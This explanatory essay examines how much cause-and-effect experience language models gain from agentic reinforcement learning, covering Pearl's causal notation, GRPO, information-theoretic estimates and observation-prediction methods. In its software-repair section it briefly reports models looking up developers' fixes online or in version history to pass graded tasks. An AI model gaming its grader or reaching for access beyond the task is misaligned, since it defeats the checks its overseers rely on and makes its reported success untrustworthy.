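# How much interventional experience agentic reinforcement learning gives language models

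## What counts as interventional experience?

Interventional experience is data in which a learner chose an action and then received its consequence. A child gains it by pushing a cup off a table, but not by watching a film of falling cups. The idea has become important for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they learn first, and mostly, from text that people wrote for other purposes. Critics argue that a system that has only read text cannot learn what its own actions would cause. Developers have begun to let models act during training, a method called agentic reinforcement learning. The model types a command, a computer runs it and returns the output, and after a number of such exchanges a program scores the result. Whether this training can teach a model the effects of actions in general depends partly on how much interventional experience it provides,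 and partly on what counts as such experience.

### Seeing and doing

The word "interventional" comes from the statistics of cause and effect, where it marks a distinction that ordinary records blur. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, a textbook, illustrate it with 700 patients who could take a new drug or leave it. Half took it. Of the 350 takers 78% recovered, against 83% of the 350 who declined. A doctor who had only those totals would conclude that the drug does harm. The same patients, split by sex, look like this:

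| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 81 of 87 recovered (93%) | 234 of 270 recovered (87%) |
| Women | 192 of 263 recovered (73%) | 55 of 80 recovered (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 recovered (78%) | 289 of 350 recovered (83%) |

Men and women each did better with the drug, but the people who took it did worse overall. In the textbook's story, estrogen hinders recovery whether or not the patient takes the drug, and women were much more likely to choose it. They made up 263 of the 350 people who took it and only 80 of those who didn't, so the overall comparison makes the drug look harmful.

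Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the notation that most researchers now use, writes the two questions differently. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an outcome Y among the cases where X happened to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if somebody stepped in and set X to x for everyone. A later chapter of the textbook, *The Effects of Interventions*, contains the calculation for the drug. It takes the recovery rate for each sex and weights it by that sex's share of all 700 patients, 357 men and 343 women:

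P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.93 × 357/700 + 0.73 × 343/700 = 0.832

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.87 × 357/700 + 0.69 × 343/700 = 0.782

The drug looks about five points worse in the raw records, but five points better when we calculate what would happen if everyone took it.

Splitting the records by sex gives the right answer, but only a reader who already knew that this was the right split could rely on it. Pearl and his co-authors show this by reprinting the same counts with the patients' blood pressure after treatment in place of their sex. In that version the drug works by lowering blood pressure, so separating patients by blood pressure hides the benefit and the totals give the right answer. Because the counts are identical in both versions, a reader can't tell from them alone which version is true.

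An experiment avoids this problem. If a coin flip determines who takes the drug, a patient's sex doesn't influence the assignment, so simply comparing the two groups gives the right answer even if nobody accounts for sex.

### Learning from records

Pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model, runs entirely on records. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, a token being a unit of about three quarters of an English word. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token the writer actually used a little more probable. It repeats this across the whole collection of text. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a model that the company trained from scratch, describes a collection of 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, academic papers,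 news and other material that people wrote.

Researchers call this passive because the text is already written, so the model's predictions don't affect what comes next. Theorists of causation divide learning methods this way. A table in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) lists supervised and unsupervised learning, which fit patterns in existing data, under "seeing". It lists multi-armed bandits, which repeatedly choose one of several options and receive that option's reward, under "doing".

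*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, uses a simple example to show what can go wrong when a model trained to predict records starts to act. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from the expert's records, which show the box and its contents but leave out what the expert knew. Every opened box in these records contains a prize, so P(prize | open box 1) = 1, and the same goes for box 2. The model then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random and predicts a prize with certainty, but the true chance is P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

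Ordinary text also often records an action but omits the observation that prompted it. A doctor's note may record the prescription but not the worried look that prompted it, and a mechanic's log may list the replaced part but not the noise the mechanic heard.

Acting corrects the delusion in the box example. If the model opens boxes itself and learns from the results, about half of its openings will turn up a frog. Its choice can depend only on what it has seen and on chance, so no hidden knowledge links the choice to the prize, just as the coin removed the link between a patient's sex and the drug. Even without acting, the model is misled less when the records include more of what guided the expert. When it can see everything that guided the expert, conditioning on an action and intervening give the same prediction, and Ortega and colleagues note that in some domains the observations are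 rich enough to come close to this.

### The objection

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make the best-known case against learning from text alone in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They define experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. They think that human data in mathematics, coding and science is nearly used up, and that imitation passes on human mistakes along with human skill. They suggest that a system that learned to reason from the thoughts of people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by running experiments and seeing the results. This argument is mainly about going beyond what humans know,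 and bears less directly on whether a reader of today's text could learn what everyday actions cause.

Sutton's own version is blunter and closer to that question. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, he grants that language models can predict what a person would say but denies that they can predict what will happen. Patel asks whether next-token prediction already involves guessing and then updating on the surprise. Sutton answers that the next token is what the model should say, which is different from what the world will do in response. "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them," he says of the training. He thinks an intelligent agent needs a "transition model", a set of beliefs about what will follow from its actions, and that this has to come from acting and watching the results.

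Sutton also complains in the interview that a language model in conversation will not be surprised by an unexpected reply, in the sense that nothing in it changes afterwards. This is a separate complaint, about whether a system keeps learning rather than where its training data came from, and it would also apply to a system that had learned everything by acting and then stopped learning.

### The reply: models now train by acting

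Language models no longer learn only by reading, which answers the complaint about their training data. After pretraining, they go through post-training, which shapes the finished model's behaviour. Part of this is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns by imitation, predicting the next token in chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the choices behind high scores more likely and those behind low scores less likely. Learning is on-policy when it uses the current model's own choices rather than a log of what another agent did. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) puts RL on the "doing" side because the learner interacts with its environment, which is also why the critics value it.

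*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tested how much a small model could learn from its own attempts, and how much pretraining it needed first. It applied RL to copies of the model saved during pretraining, using school mathematics problems and scoring each solution by its final answer. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the share of correct answers from about 2% to about 18%, though the model never saw a worked solution. That was the best of four runs, and some runs at this stage brought no improvement. Results became stable after about 10 billion tokens, when the model could produce better attempts to learn from.

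In agentic RL, the model takes several actions and sees a result after each. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the parts of this process. An environment is a set of computer-executable rules that determine which actions are available, how each one changes the state, what the agent then observes, and what signals come back, such as a test result. A task is a goal within an environment, together with its constraints, starting conditions and a way to check success. A rollout, which Zhang and colleagues call a trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task.

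Suppose the environment is a computer holding a program's source code, and the task is to fix a bug so that a given set of tests passes. The model opens a file and receives its contents. It edits a line, runs the tests and receives an error message. Each action, together with the observation that follows it, is a step. (Engineers also call one update of the weights a step.) The rollout ends when the model signals that it is finished, and the tests determine the score. One environment can hold many tasks and one task can yield many rollouts, so the number of tasks is a poor guide to the number of actions.

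Training of this kind is now an ordinary part of building a model. Microsoft AI describes an RL stage in which its model learns to use external tools to interact with environments, and the company trained a separate specialist for agentic coding and tool use. Silver and Sutton point out that coding skill increasingly depends on execution feedback, where an agent runs code and observes the result. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking program. They expect this kind of experience to eventually dwarf human data.

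Sutton sets a stricter standard on his own than in the joint essay. Patel asks him why RL on top of a language model is not a productive direction, given the models' success at olympiad mathematics. Sutton replies that mathematics is a special case, because working out the consequences of assumptions is like planning, whereas the empirical world "has to be learned". This seems at odds with the essay, which offers AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, as an early sign of the new era. He also rejects the idea that pretraining gives a useful head start, because a system with no goal has no truth against which to check its prior beliefs. That objection has force against pretraining alone, but much less once a task comes with tests that pass or fail.

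There is also a formal argument for training a model on passive data before letting it act. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) examines the same delusion as the box example and shows that retraining on data in which the action depends on the right information removes it. The paper argues that this order saves effort because most of the data goes into learning things like the rules of a game or the grammar of a language. A model can learn these passively and then needs little more data to lose the delusion. But the argument covers only the situation in which the model gets to act, so it doesn't show that opening boxes will correct a false belief about drugs.

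Text also records many experiments and their results, so a model trained only on text still learns about interventions that others made.

### Four tests

The dispute, then, is about how much of a model's training has the features that made opening the boxes informative. We can identify these features by asking four questions about any source of data, whether the learner is a language model, a robot or a child.

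For experience to count as interventional, the learner must have chosen the action. An expert's log doesn't meet this condition, however detailed it is, because the expert may have acted on something the log omits. Records of a different model's actions don't meet it either.

For experience to count as interventional, something outside the learner must determine what happens next, whether a running program, a physical object or another person. Silver and Sutton give the example of a system that proposes a cake recipe. If an expert reads the recipe and rates it as good, the rating is a prejudgement, because nobody has baked the cake. If a user bakes the cake, eats it and reports that it was dry, the report measures a consequence. People can therefore be part of the learner's environment. As Silver and Sutton remark, a dog learns entirely from experience, and dealing with humans is part of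 that experience.

Learners differ in how much of the response to their actions they see. A model may receive the full text of an error message, or only a single score at the end of a long attempt. Sutton says in the interview that a transition model comes from everything the learner senses and that the reward is a small part of it, so it matters a good deal how much of the response is visible.

Whether a response changed the learner depends on what counts as a change. Silver and Sutton allow any means of adaptation, including adaptation "in-context", where a model reads an error message and tries another command while its weights stay fixed. Sutton wants what an agent learns during its life to go into the weights. The same conversation can meet the first standard and fail the second, because a change of approach within it disappears when the conversation ends, unless training later writes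 it into the weights.

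## Does training on single-answer problems count?

In single-answer RL, the model reads a question and writes one response, which may run to tens of thousands of tokens. A program scores the response and the attempt ends. Developers have improved their models' mathematical ability largely in this way, with millions of attempts. The model's action has a consequence, but the only consequence is a score, so it isn't obvious that these attempts count as interventional experience.

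### One equation, eight responses

The equation √(3 − √(3 + x)) = x is a simplified version of a problem in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek on how it trained a model to reason. The solution is x = 1, because √(3 + 1) is 2 and √(3 − 2) is 1.

The training program gives the model this question eight times. The model picks its tokens with some randomness, so the responses differ. Some get the algebra right, and others make a mistake and get a wrong number. The model has instructions to put its final answer in a marked place, so a program can find it and compare it with the stored answer. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Suppose three responses match.

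A score of 1 means little on its own, since on an easy question almost every response earns it. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's researchers introduced a method that compares each response with the others in its group, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is that response's score, mean(r) is the group's average score and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. With three correct responses out of eight, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. The advantages are then:

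- each correct response: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29
- each wrong response: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. Training makes the tokens in the three correct responses more probable and those in the five wrong ones less probable, with a limit on how much the objective rewards changing any one token's probability. This is crude because a correct response may contain a pointless detour, which the update also strengthens, and a wrong response may go wrong only in its last line. DeepSeek's researchers also tried using a second model to score each reasoning step separately.

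The size of each advantage depends on the whole group's results. If seven of the eight responses were correct, each of those would get only +0.38, and the one failure would get −2.65. If all eight were correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. *AgentMath* (2025), which uses the same formula, adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO doesn't need this network, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that it usually needs far more responses per question because it calculates advantages only by comparing responses with each other.

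### From 16 responses to 128

DeepSeek first applied RL to its pretrained model without any supervised fine-tuning, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each of the 10,400 weight updates used 32 questions with 16 sampled responses per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it began to stop and recheck its work. DeepSeek left proofs out of the mathematics questions because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is correct.

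Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 in much the same way in 2026, but with far more questions. The run, which the company calls its STEM climb, used more than 5 million question-and-answer samples from textbooks, academic documents, forums, competition archives and commercial suppliers. Mathematics makes up 58.5% of them, physics 13.2% and chemistry 10.9%. Another 160,000 problems come from competitive programming, where the model has to write a program that solves a puzzle.

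Microsoft AI sampled up to 128 responses to each question. It first sampled 16 and dropped the question if fewer than 5% or more than 80% of them succeeded. It then sampled the rest and dropped the full group if its success rate fell outside 10% to 80%, because comparing responses provides little information when nearly all of them have the same score.

### What the response changes

Training on single-answer problems easily passes two of the four tests from the previous section. The model chose the action, since it wrote the response itself, and Microsoft AI discards responses from any copy more than 40 updates old. The score also changes the learner, because training uses it to update the weights.

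Single-answer problems do poorly on the other two criteria. A grader outside the model determines the score, but it only compares the response with an answer written beforehand. The equation has the same solution whatever the model writes, so there is no state for the action to change. The model also sees almost nothing of what follows. It isn't shown the correct answer or where its algebra went wrong, and the score affects it only through an update to its weights.

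The definition of "doing" in formal theory is broader and includes multi-armed bandits, and single-answer RL is a bandit with an enormous number of options. I think this classification is right, because the model learns how its own responses affect its score. This can correct false confidence, much as opening boxes corrected the model that always expected a prize. DeepSeek-R1-Zero probably learned to recheck its work in this way. But the model learns only about its own reasoning this way, and nothing about cups, computers or other people.

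A model gets no outside feedback while it writes a long response, even if we count each line as an action because the model reads it before writing the next. If the model writes that √4 is 3, nothing outside the model corrects the mistake, and the next line may build on it.

Single-answer mathematics adds close to nothing to a model's experience of the world, but it may still make the model better at acting. Mixing STEM problems into Microsoft AI's agentic training improved the model's software engineering and tool use, while the agentic tasks neither helped nor harmed its single-response STEM work. The STEM problems may have helped because careful reasoning is useful in any task, including one where the model can look at results.

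### When the response is a program

Competitive programming is harder to classify. The model still writes one response, but the response is a program, and the training system runs it on test inputs that the model never sees. The run has a real outcome, since the program may finish, crash or exceed its time limit. In Silver and Sutton's recipe example, this corresponds to baking the cake. DeepSeek used 17,000 problems of this type, plus 8,000 in which the model had to repair a real bug so that a set of tests would pass.

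When a model trains on single-answer programming problems, it doesn't see what happens when its program runs. One program may crash while another gives correct results ten seconds too late, and if the score is pass or fail, both get zero. To learn that a certain kind of loop is slow, the model has to write many programs with and without it, while the training updates gradually favour the ones that pass. I would count this as interventional experience, but with nearly all of the consequences hidden from the model.

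The case changes if the model can run Python while working on the problem. It could compute √(3 − √(3 + x)) for x = 2, get 0.874, and conclude that 2 is not the solution. It could also mistype a function's name and read an error message. In both cases the model chose an action, a program outside it determined the result, and the model saw that result in time to use it. *AgentMath* trains a tool-using mathematics model with the group-relative formula, applied to whole rollouts, so the weights change too. That passes all four tests, although the environment is tiny and can teach a model very little besides a good deal about Python.

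A problem's subject is a poor guide to whether training on it counts as interventional experience. A mathematics problem with a code interpreter provides more of that experience than a programming problem without one. DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators, so its training provided less interventional experience than training with tools would have.

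### How much does a score tell the model?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimated how little information this kind of training provides in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He counted in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. His estimates come to this:

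| Training | Assumption | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the very start | Any of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens could come next | At most about 16 |
| Pretraining, once the model knows how common each token is | The context doesn't help yet | About 11 |
| Pretraining, for most of its length | The context makes the next token fairly predictable | About 3 |
| RL on long reasoning problems | One pass-or-fail score per 10,000 tokens or more | Under 0.0001 |
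| RL on long agentic tasks | One pass-or-fail score per million tokens or more | Under 0.000001 |

The lengths in the last two rows are rougher than the rest. Ord based the figure of 10,000 tokens on DeepSeek-R1, which used about 12,000 per competition problem. For agentic tasks, he started from tests in which METR, an AI evaluation organisation, let OpenAI's o3 model use about 16 million input and output tokens per task. He guessed that a million of these might be output.

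The limit of one bit is a true ceiling for a pass-or-fail score, and training reaches it only when the model succeeds half the time. If the chance of success is p, the score carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. With three correct responses out of eight this is 0.95 bits each, or at most 7.6 bits for the whole group. At the edges of Microsoft AI's filter, where 10% or 80% of responses succeed, it is 0.47 and 0.72 bits. A score with more levels could carry more. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score, for instance, had a second part for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Ord allows that partial credit would raise the ceiling but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

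The pretraining figures are less firm. The 16 bits are a ceiling, and the 3 bits are Ord's judgement of how much is left to learn once the model predicts well. He checks the 3 bits against the size of GPT-4, which he puts at about a trillion weights, or 30 trillion bits of storage, trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That is enough storage for 3 bits per token, but it doesn't show that the weights hold that much. The ratio of up to a million therefore compares the most a model could learn by each method. Ord says that a higher ceiling doesn't guarantee more learning, though he thinks a gap this large probably matters.

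At one bit each, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. The model had already read 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, which at 3 bits each is 44 trillion bits, around eight million times as many. Yet training on those attempts raised the competition score from 15.6% to 77.9%, so the number of bits doesn't measure how much a model improves.

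*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests that RL works because every bit of a score is about whether the model solved the problem, while most of the bits in pretraining are about exact wording, which has little to do with solving it. The essay's best evidence is that RL works better than training a model to predict its own successful responses token by token. That method supplies far more bits from the same text, so the number of bits can't be what decides the result. The essay is openly speculative, and it accepts part of Ord's case. A few relevant bits can improve a strong model slightly, but they couldn't teach a model language from scratch.

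This fits the explanation from DeepSeek's researchers, who think that pretraining on mathematics and code had already made the model able to produce plausible solutions, and that RL picked out the good ones. The small-model experiments in the previous section also suggest this.

Ord's explanation is that RL teaches deep but narrow skills that don't transfer to other tasks. He recalls that when DeepMind trained a system on one Atari game, it usually became harder to teach it another, and he expects RL to produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pretraining runs. The 2026 essay also argues that RL improves the rewarded task and has little effect on others. This agreement is more worrying than the ratio of a million for anyone hoping that a model will learn the effects of actions in general.

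In a separate argument, Ord later used OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that developers need about 10,000 times more RL computing to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computing when it answers (*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) that the data on RL scaling is thin. Neither side's figures measure how much a model learns from a single attempt.

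The count of bits also mixes different kinds of information. The 44 trillion bits from pretraining are about what people wrote and, like the totals for the 700 patients, may not determine what would happen if somebody intervened. A score provides far fewer bits, but they are about something the model did.

An observation can carry many bits, like pretraining text, and also show the consequence of the model's own action, like a score. Suppose a model runs a command and gets back a 500-token error message. At the 3 bits per token that Ord allows for pretraining, the message could carry 1,500 bits about the result of that command, while the final score adds at most one. Ord's estimate counts only the score. This omits nothing in the equation example, because the model never receives an observation. In agentic training, it could omit most of what the environment reveals, though how much of that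 reaches the weights depends on whether the update includes the observation tokens.

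## What does a model learn from one agentic episode?

In agentic RL, one attempt at a task can return pages of output from the model's own commands, followed by a single score. Developers usually train the model only on the choices it made and the resulting score. The output helps the model choose its next command but isn't a training target, so a model can go through thousands of rollouts without ever being trained to predict what a command will do.

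### A repair from start to finish

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 to repair software. Each task comes in a container, a sealed-off computer system that holds a program's source code at one point in its history and everything the program needs to run. The model receives a description of the problem and two tools. One runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer, and returns their output. The other replaces an exact piece of text in a file with another.

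Suppose the program has a function that converts times such as "1h30m" into minutes, and users report that it returns 30 instead of 90. A successful rollout could go like this:

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the code for the function's name | The file and line where it begins |
| 2 | Print the file | Sixty lines of Python |
| 3 | Change `total = value * unit` to `total += value * unit` | Confirmation of the edit |
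| 4 | Run the function on "1h30m" | An error, because `total` has no starting value |
| 5 | Insert `total = 0` above the loop | Confirmation of the edit |
| 6 | Run the function again | 90 |
| 7 | Run the program's tests | All pass |

After each action, a controlling program runs the command and adds the output to the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes more. Earlier text stays in place, so at step 5 the model can still read the file it opened at step 2. The rollout ends when the model replies without using a tool or exceeds a limit on steps, time or length.

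A grader then restores any test files the model changed, adds tests the model has never seen, and runs them in the same container. Microsoft AI picked these tests by running the program's test suite before and after the human developers' fix. Tests that failed before the fix and passed after must now pass, and tests that passed both times must still pass. An AI judge may also rate qualities that tests miss. Some models searched for the developers' solution online or in the program's version history, so Microsoft AI restricts internet access and deletes later versions of the code.

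### One score for seven steps

Microsoft AI applies credit "uniformly across all tokens from all policy steps", so every token the model wrote in a rollout gets the same credit. In GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task, this credit is the rollout's advantage.

Suppose 2 of 16 rollouts succeed. That is realistic for a small model. In *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study of models that work at a command line, success rates were often below 15%. With 2 successes in 16, the formula from the previous section gives each successful rollout an advantage of +2.65 and each failed one −0.38.

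Every token the model wrote in the repair gets +2.65. Training therefore strengthens the faulty edit at step 3 as much as the correction at step 5, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the mistake in the same place. If a failed rollout began with the same sensible search, training on that rollout makes the search less likely.

These errors partly cancel over many rollouts, because sensible choices are more common in successful rollouts. But the model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, this happens in 44% of groups of 16 (0.95¹⁶).

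Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParaAgent* that a single final score can't show which step went wrong. They add one score for writing each step in the required format and another for planning and calling tools in a workable order. However, their formula averages each score over the rollout before calculating advantages, so every step still gets the same total. The added scores also mostly measure whether the model followed a prescribed plan rather than what its actions caused.

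### Reading without predicting

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, give a general form for what agentic RL minimises. With the same credit for every step, it is:

L = − Σₜ A · log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is what the model writes at step t, hₜ is its context at that point, π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability it gave to writing aₜ, and A is the rollout's advantage. Minimizing L raises the probability of actions with a positive A and lowers the probability of the rest. The observations appear only in hₜ, as input, so no term in L measures how well the model predicted them.

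The training program uses loss masking, which excludes every token the model didn't write from the RL update. When a test run returns "all tests pass", the model didn't choose those words, so the score isn't feedback on them. If the update covered them too, successful rollouts could train the model to write the test result itself instead of waiting for it.

Developers often apply the same mask when a model learns by imitation. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) fine-tuned a model on 9 million examples containing 44.5 billion tokens. They masked system instructions, users' messages and tool outputs, so only 27.0 billion tokens (60.8%) counted toward the training loss.

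### What the score can still teach

A model can learn something about effects even with masking. The update at step 5 makes the model more likely to add a starting value after reading that error, so it learns a good response. The update also covers any reasoning the model writes before a command. If the model writes that an edit will crash unless `total` starts at zero, and the rollout succeeds, training strengthens that prediction along with the rest of the model's output.

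Models sometimes write down what they expect the environment to return. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) checked these predictions against the actual output on a set of command-line tasks and found that 69.9% were correct. The share rose to 78.3% after RL that trained the model to imitate environments. Both figures cover only the steps where the model wrote down a prediction.

A model can't learn from the score about consequences that don't affect the score. If the repair also deleted a log file that no test checks, the score would be the same. A failed rollout might contain the most informative error message in its group, but training only makes everything the model did in that rollout slightly less likely. Lu and colleagues argue that standard RL leaves agents prone to invalid operations, irreversible changes and failures that show up late.

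Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether RL makes models better at predicting terminal output. They measured smaller models' cross-entropy on the terminal output in 2,168 rollouts by a stronger model. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next. RL on the score alone barely changed cross-entropy, although the same training made one model much better at choosing commands, raising its success rate on held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%.

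This may be partly because the output was already fairly predictable. A model with 14 billion weights that was not trained on observations had a cross-entropy of 0.24 (about 0.35 bits per token) on tasks like those in training and 0.39 (about 0.56 bits per token) on a different set. At these rates, a 500-token error message carries 170 to 280 bits, well below the 1,500 implied by Ord's pretraining figure but still far more than the score carries.

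Montgomery, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *ObsSpec*, found something similar while trying to speed up training. They trained a separate model with only 0.6 billion weights to guess terminal output, so that the main model could start its next step before the command finished. Its guesses matched the output exactly in 66.4% of attempts. A file listing or a confirmed edit often contains little new information, so a count of observation tokens greatly overstates how much a model could learn from them.

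### Training on the observations

The simplest remedy is to put the observations back into training, but with a different objective. Shrivastava and colleagues call their method ECHO. It adds a second term to the RL objective:

L = L_GRPO + λ · L_Env

L_Env is the cross-entropy on the terminal output, so the model is trained to predict what its own commands print, just as it was trained to predict text in pretraining. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this loss. The method needs no extra rollouts, and failed rollouts are as usable as successful ones.

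The researchers trained three models with and without the second term, then gave each model five attempts at the 89 tasks in TerminalBench-2.0, a hard set of command-line problems. Their percentages correspond to these successes out of 445 attempts:

| Starting model | Before RL | RL on the score | RL plus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 12 | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B, first fine-tuned on a stronger model's rollouts | 25 | 34 | 35 |
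| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 23 | 48 |

The success rate roughly doubled from a very low base for two of the models and barely rose for the third. The evidence from easier tasks is firmer. On 100 held-out tasks, with eight attempts at each, prediction raised the three models' success rates by between 5 and 10 percentage points. In some settings the models even improved on unfamiliar tasks by training on observations alone, without a score.

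Prediction also improved, but mostly on tasks like those in training, where the 14-billion-weight model's cross-entropy fell from 0.24 to 0.07. On the different set, it fell only from 0.39 to 0.31. Both sets consist of command-line work, so neither gain shows that the model learned about effects outside a terminal.

The second term can also do harm. The researchers settled on λ = 0.05, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into useless rollouts with predictable output. L_Env applies only to the output, so it doesn't directly reward commands with predictable results, but both terms change the same weights.

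### Noise and surprise

Some observations are impossible to predict. A page in an online shop may contain random product codes, and the same action in the same situation may lead to different results. Cross-entropy produces the largest gradients on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, so much of the training update goes toward fitting this noise.

Lu and colleagues replace the loss −log p with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the token. This changes the size of the push on a token from 1 − p to p(1 − p), which for a token with a 1% chance is a drop from 0.99 to about 0.01. They also drop tokens the model already predicts confidently, and train only on observations that followed the model's least certain choices. Groups of rollouts that mostly fail teach the model least through the score, so they get more prediction training on their observations.

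The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, improved from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop, a mock online shop. The 7-billion-weight model gained 3 points on ALFWorld and 4 on WebShop. On questions that required searching for documents, a 3-billion-weight model gained about one point.

Ignoring unlikely tokens can discard useful information. In the repair, the model predicted that its edit at step 3 would work, so it gave the error at step 4 a low probability. That error is the most useful part of the rollout for learning what the edit does, but the 1 − p rule treats it much like a random product code, because probability alone can't separate an informative surprise from noise.

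*Model What Matters* (2026) tries to separate them by training only on the parts of an observation that the model's next response drew on. Those parts would probably include the error, because step 5 responds to it, but not a random code. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) notes that this selection still doesn't estimate whether the task will succeed, and that all these methods judge a prediction by how closely it matches the real observation. It describes an alternative in which a separate model predicts what would follow each candidate action, and a critic (a network that estimates how well an attempt is going) rates the predicted result.

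### Several actions from the same state

An ordinary rollout shows what followed one action at each point, but not what would have followed another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected these missing comparisons in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. At each point in records of expert behaviour, they had the model propose several actions of its own, executed each one and stored the result. They then trained the model to predict these results before training it to imitate the expert, without using any score.

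This is close to an experiment in the sense of the drug example. The situation is the same for every action, so it can't cause a difference in what follows. The model also meets the requirement that the learner choose the action, although an expert led it to that point.

The method beat imitation alone on all eight benchmarks, for three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The gains ranged from about one point on search questions to 18 points on WebShop. Using more alternative actions per state generally helped. On WebShop, the method trained on an eighth of the expert records beat imitation trained on all of them.

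Two comparisons suggest that the results of the alternative actions matter. In the first, the researchers trained an 8-billion-weight model on the same alternative actions, but only as examples of worse choices, without their results. It scored 53.1% on WebShop, against 47.3% for imitation and 58.6% for predicting the results. However, the training without results collapsed early, so an unstable method may explain part of its lower score compared with predicting the results. In the second, the model trained on written explanations of why the expert's action was right. Explanations written without trying the alternatives lowered the score to 25.0%, and explanations based on the alternatives' results raised it to 58.2%.

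The benefit carried over to unfamiliar versions of the same environments. On new ALFWorld tasks, the 8-billion-weight model improved from 63.3% to 78.1%. On three of the benchmarks, the researchers then continued training with RL, and models with early experience ended with higher scores than those that had only imitated experts. The full set of benchmarks includes shopping, household chores, travel planning and simulated science, which is more variety than command-line training offers, but the researchers trained a separate model for each one. The results therefore don't show that learning the consequences of actions in one setting helps in another.

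### Rollouts as pretraining data

Developers can also reuse rollouts after RL. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model that the Russian technology company Yandex trained from scratch, describes adding trajectories from the company's own RL runs to the final stage of pretraining. That stage used 280 billion tokens, after 17.5 trillion tokens of general pretraining, and also included worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems and several other kinds of tool-use records.

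Yandex compared copies of the model from before and after this stage, fine-tuning both in the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, the share solved rose from 31.0% to 54.2%. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations with tools, it rose from 69.1% to 73.8%. Yandex didn't test the RL rollouts separately, so these gains can only be attributed to the whole stage. In another comparison, which isolates the effect of agentic data a little better, a model that had seen agentic data of all kinds in pretraining later trained more stably under RL and reached a higher level than one that hadn't.

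Ordinary pretraining trains a model to predict every token, so including unmasked rollouts would train it to predict each command's output as well as the command. Yandex doesn't specify whether it masks the outputs. If it does, the new model learns to imitate the earlier model's actions but doesn't train on their consequences.

An earlier model chose these actions, so for the new model they are records, not interventional experience. They are still better records than most human text. In the box example, the records misled the model because they left out what the expert knew. A rollout includes everything the earlier model read before each action and leaves out only what that model knew from its own training.

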